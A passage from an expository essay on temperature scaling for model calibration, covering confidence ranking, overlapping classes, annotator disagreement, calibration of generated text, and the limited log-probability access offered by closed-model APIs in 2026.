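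Temperature scaling swaps the confidence ranking of two inputs whenever their confidences cross at a temperature between 1 and the fitted T, and many networks need temperatures near 2. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but one crossing in that range is enough to swap them. Experiments are a better guide to how much the order changes in practice.

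Rabanser and Papernot trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and compared each with an ideal ranking that puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With such a ranking, a model that is right 80% of the time could abstain on the lowest-ranked 20% of cases and make no mistakes on the rest. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three networks but hardly brought them closer to the ideal. Ensembles of five networks came closest, because averaging several predictions can move a doubtful answer down the order. Of the earlier studies Rabanser and Papernot cite, one found that temperature scaling helped models decide when to abstain, while another warned that calibration may make those decisions worse.

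Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied the same question on medical images. A model marks the blood vessel pixels in a photograph of the retina, and a rule selects which pixels a person should check. Maganti estimated uncertainty in two ways, from 30 predictions with dropout and from predictions on six flipped or rotated copies of the image.

| Source of uncertainty | Fitted T | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Ranking of errors, before and after |
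|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1.20 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.722 |
| Flipped or rotated copies | 1.35 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.881 |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Scaling left this chance unchanged and didn't improve any referral rule, but the source of uncertainty made a large difference. When a person checked 25% of the pixels in each image, the error rate among the remaining pixels fell by 42% with the first method and by 80% with the second.

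This is weak evidence that scaling harms calibration. The study is a preprint with 20 test images and four calibration images, and ECE was already low before scaling. The unchanged ranking is more reliable, but mainly because it follows from the arithmetic for two classes.

### When classes overlap

Some inputs could belong to more than one class. A blurred photograph might show a husky or a wolf, and even a perfect model could only give each a probability of 50%. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge) proves that temperature scaling fails on such data under certain conditions.

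Their theorem concerns tasks with many classes, all about equally common, where a substantial share of the classes overlap with a few others. The network must have learned every training label, giving the labelled class a logit well above the rest, and the other logits must be close together. The high logit must also change little between a training example and new inputs near it. Under these conditions, the theorem applies to any temperature, even one chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities.

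For example, a network with 100 classes might classify a photograph from the overlap between huskies and wolves, where the true label is husky half the time and wolf half the time. The nearest training photograph was labeled husky, so the network gives husky a logit of 10 and each of the other 99 classes a logit of 0.

| Probabilities | Husky | Wolf | Each other class | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
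| Before scaling | 99.6% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 5.00 |
| At the best temperature, about 2.2 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.99 |
| Equal for every class | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4.61 |
| True probabilities | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

Raising T moves probability from husky to the 99 other classes in equal shares, so wolf gets no more than goldfish. The remaining excess loss, 2.99 − 0.69, is half the logarithm of 99, so it grows with the number of classes. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, under their conditions, the excess grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The loss of a uniform guess also grows at this rate, and in that sense they describe the scaled model as no better than random.

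ECE would not reveal this failure. The scaled model is 50% confident in husky and right half the time, so its top confidence is calibrated, and the error is in the probabilities of the other classes. If half the photographs came from outside the overlap, where the network is always right, and had the same pattern of logits, the best temperature would give a top confidence of 75% on every photograph. Accuracy would be 100% outside the overlap and 50% inside it, so the errors would cancel as they did for the two groups of scans.

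A change to training can avoid the problem. Mixup trains a network on blends of examples, with labels blended in the same proportions, so a picture made of 70% husky and 30% wolf has a target of 70% husky and 30% wolf. When classes overlap, their blends fall in the region between their examples, and the network learns to give both classes some probability there. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, under some conditions on the data, a version of Mixup keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many classes there are and however much they overlap. This version blends one more example than the input has dimensions, which is impractical for images, but they conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks.

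Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. They trained networks on standard image sets after switching some labels between pairs of classes to create overlap. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at a 50% switching rate, log loss was 4.18 for ordinary training with temperature scaling and 1.50 for Mixup without it. But SVHN has only ten classes, and giving each a probability of 10% produces a log loss of 2.30. A high enough temperature brings any model close to those equal probabilities, so a temperature fitted on data like the test data should produce a log loss of about 2.30 or lower.

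The same problem is clearer in their artificial task with two classes. When the classes overlapped almost completely, log loss was 4.30 after scaling and 0.82 with ordinary Mixup. Answering 50% every time gives 0.69, so a well-fitted temperature would have beaten Mixup on this task. These results probably overstate how badly temperature scaling fails in practice, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

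### Labels on which people disagree

A calibration set normally records one right answer for each example. When the people labelling an example disagree, researchers usually keep the majority's answer. If 70 out of 100 people think a sentence supports a claim, the recorded label is the same as if all 100 thought so.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that fitting the temperature T to majority-vote labels makes it too low when people disagree about the answer. If 70% of people choose an answer, a model that also picks it gets a lower log loss the closer its confidence is to 100%, so such examples pull T down.

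Tao and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with three clusters of points. People agree about two clusters but split 70 to 30 on the middle one. They trained a network and fitted its temperature, using majority labels for both. The fitted temperature of 0.62 raised the network's confidence. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the full range of people's answers. The remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

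Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on real disagreements. CIFAR-10H has about 51 people's labels for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, and ChaosNLI has 100 people's judgments on whether one sentence follows from another. Dogah fitted one temperature on single labels and another on the spread of people's answers, then compared both sets of probabilities with that spread on other examples. The difference in Brier score averaged 0.003 for three image models and 0.079 for the language models. The results for language were:

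| Sentence pairs from | Model | Brier score, T from single labels | Brier score, T from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| SNLI | BERT-base | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| SNLI | BERT-large | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| MNLI | DistilBERT | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| MNLI | BERT-large | 0.232 | 0.158 |

The temperatures fitted on people's answers were about 1.3 times as high as those fitted on the labels for images, and between 2.2 and 3.5 times as high for language. Both corrections use a single temperature, so the comparison shows a fault in the labels, not in using one temperature. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, left gaps of about the same size.

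The language figure may also overstate the effect of the labels, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous sentence pairs, so if the single-label examples were easier, part of the gap comes from the difference in difficulty. The models are also small and old by current standards, and on the MNLI pairs they were right only 50–53% of the time.

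A better calibration set need not cost much more. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen person's label per example worked as well as the full spread of answers. Across many examples, those labels include the right share of minority answers, which a majority vote removes. Benchmark organizers who have already collected several labels per example could therefore keep the individual labels.

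### What richer corrections can fix

People who would leave calibration to users can reply that most of these failures come from using a single temperature. Joy and colleagues predict a separate temperature for each input. Their method uses the classifier's internal features to measure how typical an input is of each class, and a small network turns those measurements into the temperature. The method leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and takes under a minute to train on most datasets. They report lower ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, although they describe the work as in progress.

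A separate temperature for each input could give the adults' and children's scans the different corrections they need. It could also improve the order in which a doctor reviews the scans by placing the children's first. It would not help with the husky, because wolf and goldfish would still have the same probability at any temperature. Matrix scaling could help with the husky, since it can learn to raise the logit for wolf whenever the logit for husky is high.

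These corrections need more data and overfit more easily. For a calibration example the classifier got right, log loss is lowest as T approaches zero, and for one it got wrong, the best T is usually very high. A flexible method that memorizes the calibration set will learn those extremes, not which new inputs are doubtful. Mistakes are also scarce. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes only about 250 in 5,000 examples. Joy and colleagues explain that learning the temperature during the classifier's training fails for a similar reason. The classifier gets almost every training example right, so the temperature keeps falling.

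Mattei and Loureiro cite work after 2017 that limited matrix scaling's many parameters and made it competitive with temperature scaling, a modest result for such a flexible method. More flexible corrections can also damage the ranking of predictions by confidence. Histogram binning gives many predictions the same confidence, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2024 study in which binning and vector scaling consistently made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

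Using a more flexible method than temperature scaling does not help if the labels are wrong. Tao and colleagues tested Dirichlet calibration, a close relative of matrix scaling. When they fitted it on majority labels, it was consistently further from people's answers than ordinary temperature scaling was. Fitting it on the full spread of answers instead gave an ECE 55–87% lower than temperature scaling with majority labels, though this reduction combines the effects of better labels and a more flexible method.

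The reply weakens the premise that the correction is easy to fit, because a user who needs one of these methods has to collect more labels, guard against overfitting and sometimes read the network's internal features.

### Which failures would change the choice of model

Poor ranking is the clearest reason to choose a different model. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. The first is always 80% confident. The second is 95% confident on half of the cases and 65% confident on the rest, and it is right at those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, so neither needs scaling. But if a hospital uses confidence to decide which half of its cases to refer to doctors, the first model will be wrong on 20% of the remaining cases and the second on only 5%. Temperature scaling cannot give the first model the second one's ability to identify doubtful cases.

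This is arguably a difference in refinement, so a benchmark could publish a measure of ranking instead of a calibration error. But if it published only accuracy, the hospital couldn't tell the two models apart. Minderer and colleagues also found that model families can differ in calibration itself after scaling.

Errors that cancel across groups matter to users whose cases come mostly from one group. A children's hospital should avoid the classifier that is right on 70% of children's scans if another is right on 80% of scans in each group, even though the two have the same overall accuracy and ECE. Publishing accuracy for each group would be enough to guide this choice. But if two models are equally accurate on children's scans and one is more overconfident about them, the hospital needs a calibration figure for that group.

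The overlap between classes matters to a doctor who wants to know which other diagnoses to rule out, but it matters less to someone who uses only the top answer, as long as its confidence is right. On SVHN, ordinary training gave a lower error rate than Mixup, but Mixup had a much lower log loss, so the choice between them would depend on the measure used. It is uncertain how far that result would hold with a better-fitted temperature.

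Disagreement between people did not change the order of the language models Dogah tested. With either temperature, DistilBERT has the best Brier score on the SNLI pairs and BERT-large has the best on the MNLI pairs. Changing the labels did make the choice of model seem less important on the MNLI pairs, where BERT-large's lead over DistilBERT shrank from 0.070 to 0.011.

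## Can it be applied to generated text?

Temperature scaling needs a fixed list of options, a logit for each, and labels showing which option was right. An image classifier has such a list, but a language model that answers in sentences has no fixed list of possible answers. At each step, the model gives a logit to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The logits therefore give probabilities for the next token, while a reader wants to know whether the finished answer is true.

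### When the answer is one token

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. If the options are labelled A to D, an evaluator can read the logits of those four letters, ignore the rest of the vocabulary and apply softmax. This makes the language model a four-class classifier. True-or-false questions work the same way, with two classes.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this format to test Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated without any correction, as long as they saw the lettered options before answering. Without letters, a model would have to divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other wording of the same answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" also lowered both accuracy and calibration.

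Those were base models, trained only to predict text. Chatbots are usually trained further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. This tends to concentrate probability on the answers that earn the highest reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. They cautioned that this might not hold after more intensive reinforcement learning.

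OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also recorded worse calibration after this kind of training. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report did not examine how the probabilities had changed. GPT-4 could still be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to medical licensing questions that GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

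### When nearly all the probability goes to one letter

Müller and colleagues used four multiple-choice tests to compare newer base models with versions tuned to follow instructions and with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All the models had downloadable weights. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated their probability this way, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs more widely and were often at least as well calibrated as the base models.

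They argue that temperature scaling can't repair such a collapse, because it can't restore information that the probabilities no longer contain. Whether they are right depends on whether the small differences near 100% still carry information. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a confidence of either 99.99% or 99%. The two look almost identical on a chart, but the gaps between the model's two logits are 9.21 and 4.60, and dividing both by 4 gives confidences of 91% and 76%. If the model is right at those rates, a temperature of 4 repairs its calibration completely. If it is right equally often in both groups, the difference carries no information and no temperature can make it useful.

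A chart of collapsed probabilities can't distinguish these cases. An evaluator would have to check whether the model's slightly less confident answers are wrong more often, or fit T on some questions and test it on others. Müller and colleagues measured calibration without rescaling the probabilities, so they didn't test their claim about what scaling could do. The success of T = 2.5 in 2022 shows that training can concentrate a model's probabilities without destroying the information in them, but the models of 2025 have had different and often heavier training, so the information may not have survived in them.

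They also warn that ECE can hide a collapse, since a model that is equally confident in every answer can still have an ECE near zero.

Even on multiple-choice questions, one temperature may not suit every user of a model. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in the others. In Chinese, its accuracy was 23.1% and its ECE was 41.9%. Underconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the accuracy, so much of that error must have been overconfidence, although the paper describes the model as underconfident outside English. A temperature that improved calibration in one language could therefore worsen it in another.

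### What a token's probability measures

Outside multiple choice, a well-calibrated token probability can differ greatly from the probability that an answer is true. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns how text continues, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers are right. Suppose that 30% of the sentences that name Australia's capital in a model's training text give it as Sydney. A model with perfect next-token calibration gives "Sydney" a probability of 30% in such sentences, although the probability that Sydney is the capital is zero.

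Fitting a temperature on ordinary text improves next-token calibration, which means the model's probabilities better match how often each token comes next. An engineer who wants the probabilities to match how often answers are true needs labels for whole answers.

Length is another problem, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the answer grows. In the second experiment by Müller and colleagues, which covered 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. If every token had a probability of 99%, a 286-token answer would have a probability of about 6%, and a 2,403-token answer about 3 in 100 billion. Neither number is much of a guide to whether the answer is right. A temperature could raise both, but a long correct answer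 would still rank below a short wrong one.

One of the methods they tested, claim-conditioned probability, is meant to separate meaning from wording. For each token, it checks whether the likely alternatives would agree with the statement or contradict it, and counts only that difference. But it still multiplies the results across the answer's tokens, so its scores fell towards zero whether the answer was right or wrong. A single mistake in judging whether two alternatives agree could also lower the whole answer's score.

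Correctness labels are also harder to get for free text. A multiple-choice answer can be checked against the right letter, but evaluators often score free text by counting the words it shares with a reference answer, or by asking another language model to judge it. Zhou and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for their main tests partly because these measures often disagree, enough to reverse a study's conclusions. Errors in such labels also affect any temperature fitted on them.

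### Scaling tokens and scaling whole answers

Even with good labels, scaling each token's logits is different from scaling the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model is asked which city hosted an event, and its answer is New York with probability 0.3, New Orleans with 0.3 and Chicago with 0.4. If "New" is one token, its probability at the first step is 0.6, and "York" and "Orleans" are then equally likely.

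| Answer | T = 1 | T = 2, whole answers | T = 2, each token | T = 0.5, whole answers | T = 0.5, each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.275 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| New Orleans | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.275 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Chicago | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Scaling whole answers at T = 2 means taking the square root of each answer's probability and dividing by the sum of the square roots. Chicago's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.37, as it would in a classifier. Scaling each token at T = 2 instead changes the first step, where "New" falls from 0.6 to 0.55 and "Chicago" rises from 0.4 to 0.45. The second step doesn't change because "York" and "Orleans" were already equally likely. Chicago therefore ends up at 0.45, even though the correction was meant to lower the model's confidence in its top answer.

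The reverse happens at T = 0.5. Scaling whole answers keeps Chicago the most likely answer, but scaling each token makes New York and New Orleans more likely than Chicago. Temperature scaling is attractive for classifiers because it never changes which answer is most likely, and a higher T always lowers that answer's probability. Neither guarantee holds for whole answers if scaling is applied to each token.

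Mattei and Loureiro give another example, a two-token model where the output becomes more predictable overall as the temperature rises over part of its range. The effect is small in this example, and they leave open how much it matters in real language models.

Software scales each token because scaling whole answers exactly is usually impossible. The denominator has to sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Mattei and Loureiro cite 2023 work by Shih and colleagues, who approximate whole-text scaling and balance quality and variety better than token-by-token scaling does. However, Shih and colleagues aimed to produce better text, not a calibrated probability that the text is true.

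### Changing the temperature while the model writes

Changing T doesn't change a classifier's prediction, but changing T while a language model is generating text changes the text. The new text may be correct more or less often, so T can change both the confidence and the accuracy it should match.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that this can work badly. They use "calibration" differently, to mean whether a model's outputs follow a distribution the user requests. They asked 12 models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with an average of 4. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of 36 such prompts, at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5.

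Most models gave valid numbers about as often at T = 1.5 as at lower temperatures, but less often at higher temperatures. GPT-OSS-20B declined sooner, giving a valid number 99% of the time at T = 1, 78% at T = 1.5, 18% at T = 2 and 0.1% at T = 3. At T = 3, no model gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time, because the extra randomness affected every token, including those needed to form a number.

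They compared this with two kinds of fine-tuning, one on the exact probability of each possible next token and one on sampled numbers. They measured error as the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the requested distribution, as a share of that distribution's main width. For Qwen3-14B, the error was 0.246 at T = 1 and 0.209 at T = 3. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.097 with exact probabilities and 0.116 with samples. Choosing the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results reduced it only to 0.133. Temperature chosen this way beat both kinds of fine-tuning on only one of the 12 models, the smallest, which rarely gave a valid number.

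After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems fell from 62% to 2% or 3%, although Qwen3-14B's rose slightly. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without any working may have hurt some models' reasoning.

These results show that adjusting the temperature can't give a model the right distribution over texts if the model ranks the wrong texts highest. They are less relevant to confidence in factual answers, where an engineer can correct the confidence score without changing the text.

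Raising the temperature also does little to reduce confident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that even at maximum temperature, language models still used phrases of certainty more often than phrases of doubt. One possible cause is training with reward models, which score a language model's answers. A reward model tested in the paper gave average scores of 4.0 to plain answers, 0.8 to answers with phrases of certainty and −1.9 to answers with phrases of doubt.

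### Scoring a finished answer

The simplest way to address these problems is to scale a separate confidence score instead of the text. The model writes its answer at its normal settings, and an evaluator then obtains and rescales a confidence score for the finished answer. Rescaling the score doesn't change the answer, and the score only has to cover two outcomes, right or wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues proposed such a score. They showed a model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the score, which they call P(True). On trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. Showing the model several of its other attempts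 at the question also helped, perhaps because a model tends to rate any single answer of its own as plausible.

They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, their chance of answering it correctly. These predictions worked well on the kind of question used in training and carried over partly to other kinds, where they were poorly calibrated.

P(True) did much worse in the long-answer experiment by Müller and colleagues. Many of the 12 models gave almost every answer a P(True) close to 1, with no meaningful relation to whether it was correct. The 2022 result came from base models and mostly short answers, while these were instruction-tuned or reasoning models that wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens. P(True) is the probability of a single token, so training that pushes the probabilities of multiple-choice letters towards 100% can do the same to "true". Asking the models to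 state their confidence as a percentage failed similarly, since most kept repeating a few high numbers.

Rescaling can again help only if wrong answers get slightly lower scores than right ones. As with the stated confidences in Humanity's Last Exam, temperature scaling can't lower a high P(True) below 50%, so a group of mostly wrong answers also needs the offset from Platt scaling.

### Grouping answers by meaning

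Another approach estimates confidence from repeated answers instead of token probabilities. An evaluator asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and uses each group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. If seven out of ten answers name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence, measured this way, matches its accuracy.

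Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, uses the same groups to measure how widely the answers are spread. It is calculated as

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of group c. With the shares above and natural logarithms, it is 0.80, and it would be zero if all ten answers agreed. It can rank questions by how uncertain the model is. But it isn't a probability, so an evaluator has to convert it into one before comparing it with accuracy. Müller and colleagues left it out of their comparison mainly because it works on individual claims, of which a long scientific answer may contain hundreds.

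Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are often semantically calibrated, although they are trained only to predict tokens. This held for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and whether they answered in a phrase or a full sentence. Further training could break this calibration. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. Asking a model to reason step by step could also break calibration.

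Reward-based training is one reason to expect overconfidence in generated text. Suppose a model's best guess is right 60% of the time. It gets the most reward for right answers by giving that guess every time, so its answers would agree 100% of the time but be right only 60% of the time.

The results of Müller and colleagues are more encouraging. Of the four scores they tested on long answers, only agreement between ten sampled answers was well calibrated, and it stayed well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models that wrote out long reasoning. They present this as extending the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues to harder questions, but it is hard to reconcile with evidence that preference training and step-by-step reasoning can break this kind of calibration. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. One of their main comparisons uses the correlation between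 confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model that was always 20 points too confident. But they also published ECE and calibration plots, which they describe as well aligned, so the measure is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Temperature scaling needs only probabilities, so an engineer can apply it to the shares. At T = 2, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. This scales whole answers directly, which is possible because the sum covers three groups instead of 10⁹⁴ texts.

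But no temperature can change a unanimous result. If all ten answers agree, the share is 100% at any T. This matters most when a model makes the same mistake every time, which Müller and colleagues list as one of the method's main weaknesses. Answers can also be unanimous by chance. An answer that a model gives 80% of the time will appear in all ten samples about 11% of the time. An engineer can correct the confidence in unanimous answers with another method, for example by replacing 100% with the share of unanimous answers that were right on labelled questions.

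Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing, which is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, as in these experiments, but much harder when they are legal summaries. The shares also depend on the sampling temperature. In the example of the three cities, Chicago's share would rise from 40% to 45% at T = 2. A fitted correction is therefore valid only for the sampling settings used to collect its labels.

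### Learning which temperature to use

Other researchers keep the token logits and make the temperature more flexible. Thermometer, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small extra model on labelled examples from several tasks. That model then predicts a temperature for a new task from its unlabelled questions. This would help users who have no labels, but it relies on the new task resembling the earlier ones. Engineers rely on a similar resemblance when they fit a correction on several hospitals and use it at another.

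*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token. Its calibration set consists of requests with answers written by GPT-4, and its tests use two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen. To score a long answer, the method generates the answer with the original model, then runs the finished text back through that model and applies the temperatures, so the text doesn't change.

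With either method, a token's probability still isn't the probability that a statement is true. A temperature trained on GPT-4's answers is fitted to how predictable GPT-4's wording is, which only partly reflects whether a claim is correct. One of the three tests for adaptive temperature scaling is MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Success there supports using the method on multiple-choice questions, but it isn't evidence that it can calibrate confidence in a paragraph.

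### What the objection gets right

Temperature scaling works with language models on multiple-choice questions when the logits still separate right answers from wrong ones. An engineer can also apply it to P(True) or to the share of samples that give each answer. But the original method, which divides a model's token logits by one number, does not generally turn them into the probability that a written answer is true, and using that number during generation changes the answer.

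This means the fix takes more work for generated text. Guo and colleagues started with confidences their classifiers already produced, but a company that deploys a chatbot has to construct a confidence score before it can correct it. The company may need to generate ten answers to every question, pay people to judge which are right, and refit the correction whenever it changes the sampling settings. The choice of score also affects how well calibrated a model appears. In the long-answer experiment, the same models looked poorly calibrated under P(True) but well calibrated when confidence was measured by agreement between answers. Anyone publishing a benchmark calibration figure for generated text therefore has to specify how they obtained the confidence scores.

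## Can it be applied to closed models?

Building a confidence score for generated text takes work even with the model's logits. Customers of a closed model can use it only through its owner's interface, which usually doesn't give them the logits. OpenAI and Google used to return some token probabilities on request, but their newest models mostly don't. Customers can still build a confidence score from the answers alone and correct it, provided they have labelled examples and the company doesn't change the model.

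### What the interfaces return in late 2026

Interfaces that share token probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. A log-probability of −0.105, for example, means 90%. According to the reference page *Create chat completion*, one of OpenAI's interfaces lets customers request log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but support varies by model.

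OpenAI's reasoning models are much more restricted. GPT-5.2 supports log-probabilities and a custom sampling temperature only with reasoning turned off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Requesting either from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano produces an error. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, offers neither, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Customers can't turn off reasoning in the GPT-6.2 models, released that November. If the GPT-5.2 rule still applies, those models can't return log-probabilities either.

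Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Programmers later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped working overnight. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and said the change was intentional. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

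The evidence for xAI is second-hand. Pydantic, which publishes software for sending requests to models, documents a setting for requesting log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens. Amux, which resells access to the models, reports that xAI accepts such requests but never returns the log-probabilities. Anthropic's interface did not offer log-probabilities for any Claude model as of 2025.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Custom sampling temperature |
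|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes, up to 20 tokens | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user | Not checked |
| Gemini 3.X | No, according to a forum reply | No effect, according to a reseller |
| Grok | Not returned, according to a reseller | Yes for Grok 4, now deprecated |

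The temperature entry for Gemini 3.X comes from EvoLink's *Gemini 全モデルインターフェース*, and the one for Grok 4 comes from Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so reasoning alone does not prevent a company from offering a temperature setting.

Companies might withhold probabilities to stop rivals from training their own models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. OpenAI gives that reason for a different restriction, which limits how customers can reuse a model's hidden reasoning. Without the probabilities, customers lose a ready-made confidence score. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a programmer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked other users for a substitute.

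### What the top few probabilities allow

When an interface returns log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, the list usually includes every lettered option in a multiple-choice question. When it does, a customer can apply temperature scaling to the options exactly as the developer would, because the method works as well with log-probabilities as with logits.

If the interface omits an option, the customer can still calculate a range for the corrected probabilities. Suppose it returns only three tokens, with A at 90%, B at 6% and C at 3%, so option D can have at most 1%. At T = 2, the corrected probability of A is 69% if D has 0% and 65% if D has 1%.

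A customer who sees only the top few probabilities can't rescale the next token over the whole vocabulary, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. With the same three visible numbers, A again gets 65% at T = 2 if the missing 1% belongs to one token. If the 1% is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, A gets only 4%, because a higher temperature raises every small probability and there are so many of them.

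Customers who can't set the sampling temperature can still rescale the probabilities they receive, so losing that control matters less for calibration. It mainly affects methods that need varied answers.

Even when the interface returns 20 tokens, a customer can only adjust the numbers it receives, while the developer can use every logit, the network's internal layers and the full reasoning, of which OpenAI shows customers at most a summary. The developer can also retrain the model to give better confidences and fit a new correction before releasing an update.

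### Asking the model for a percentage

The simplest substitute is verbalised confidence, a probability that the model states in its answer. Humanity's Last Exam uses it for this reason. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that chatbots' stated confidences were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models tended to be overconfident and mostly stated multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%.

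A customer can apply temperature scaling to a stated confidence without the model's logits. Any probability c has a matching logit, log(c/(1 − c)), so the corrected confidence is

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The customer asks the model a set of labelled questions, records each stated confidence and whether the answer was right, and fits T to those records. If answers given at 95% are right 70% of the time, a T of about 3.5 lowers 95% to 70%. It also lowers 80% to about 60%, which may or may not match the accuracy of those answers.

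*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tests this correction on three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions come from two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and SciQ (science exams), and from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SimpleQA. Each cell gives ECE before and after scaling, averaged over five runs.

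| Questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.069, 0.023 | 0.085, 0.081 | 0.106, 0.027 |
| SciQ | 0.021, 0.008 | 0.041, 0.005 | 0.034, 0.008 |
| Natural Questions | 0.322, 0.016 | 0.330, 0.015 | 0.304, 0.129 |
| SimpleQA | 0.325, 0.183 | 0.113, 0.111 | 0.056, 0.056 |

The Natural Questions result for GPT-4.1 is strong evidence that people outside the company can recalibrate a closed model. The model's stated confidence was off by 32 percentage points on average, and fitting a single number reduced the gap to less than 2 points. Scaling lowered ECE in 11 of the table's 12 cases and left it below 0.03 in seven.

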